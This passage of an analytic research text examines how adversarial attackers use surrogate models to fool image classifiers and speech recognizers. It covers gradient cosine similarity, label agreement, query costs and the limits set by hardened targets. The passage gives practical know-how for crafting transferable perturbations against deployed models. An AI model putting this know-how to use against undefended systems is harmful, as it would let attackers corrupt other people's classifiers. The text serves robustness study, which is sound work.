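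Even when the surrogate differed from the target only in the random choices made in training, the attack fell 8 to 9 points short of the white-box attack. Two such models should be about equally accurate, so the gap probably comes from differences in their gradients. These differences are the same kind as in the two-value example, but much smaller. The study has no error bars, and a second training run might change the figures somewhat.

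The low figures for the base model are specific to these targets, because Nafez and colleagues had trained them to withstand perturbations made on that model. Against ordinary versions of the same four systems, perturbations made on the base model alone raised the mean word error rate from 14% to 92%. An attacker may therefore need no surrogate training if the target is undefended and built on a public model, as the earlier results on image backbones also suggest.

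### Replacing the target or suggesting directions

A surrogate that replaces the target has to be accurate enough without any correction. If the shortest perturbation that fools the target has length d and the ℓ2 limit is ε, the formula of Demontis and colleagues implies that a single step on the surrogate succeeds only when α is at least d/ε. In the earlier ImageNet figures, the white-box perturbation averaged 0.37 and the limit was 12.3, so α would need to be only 0.03. But this assumes that both gradients stay constant over a distance 33 times as long as the white-box perturbation. In practice they change, so the surrogate's gradient must keep pointing in a useful direction over the whole path, and the surrogate probably needs to match the target much more closely.

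A surrogate must be more accurate when the perturbation limit is smaller or the target is hardened. If the shortest successful perturbation is nearly as long as the limit allows, α must be close to 1. Even that is not enough for many images. With a limit of 4/255, a strong white-box attack fooled the hardened Swin-L on only 26% of images, and no surrogate can be expected to do better than the target's own gradient.

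Agreement can still be a useful sign of progress while an attacker trains a surrogate. In SemiAdv's CIFAR-10 tests, attack success rose almost in step with agreement as the number of labels grew. Those tests kept the architecture and the attack the same, however, and agreement is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of surrogate.

A surrogate that only suggests directions has no comparable minimum accuracy. Its errors increase the number of queries but need not make the attack fail, because the attacker can measure each direction and fall back on random ones. By the earlier estimate for ImageNet, a surrogate gradient with α = 0.1 is as useful for a single step as about 1,520 random queries, although an attacker who followed it without measuring it would lose 90% of the white-box effect.

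The sign of α does not matter, as with the Subspace Attack's reference models, so even the surrogate with a cosine similarity of −0.8 would be an excellent guide. A surrogate is useless only if its gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's, and neither accuracy nor agreement can rule that out.

An attacker who sees scores can directly estimate α, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. P-RGF's method needs about a dozen queries to do this at one image, with a typical error of roughly a fifth. Measuring how often the two models' labels agree, to within five percentage points, can take almost 400 queries, and agreement is less useful for deciding which way to move the image. An attacker who sees only hard labels can still measure agreement with one query per image, but estimating α requires a search for the decision boundary and many more queries.
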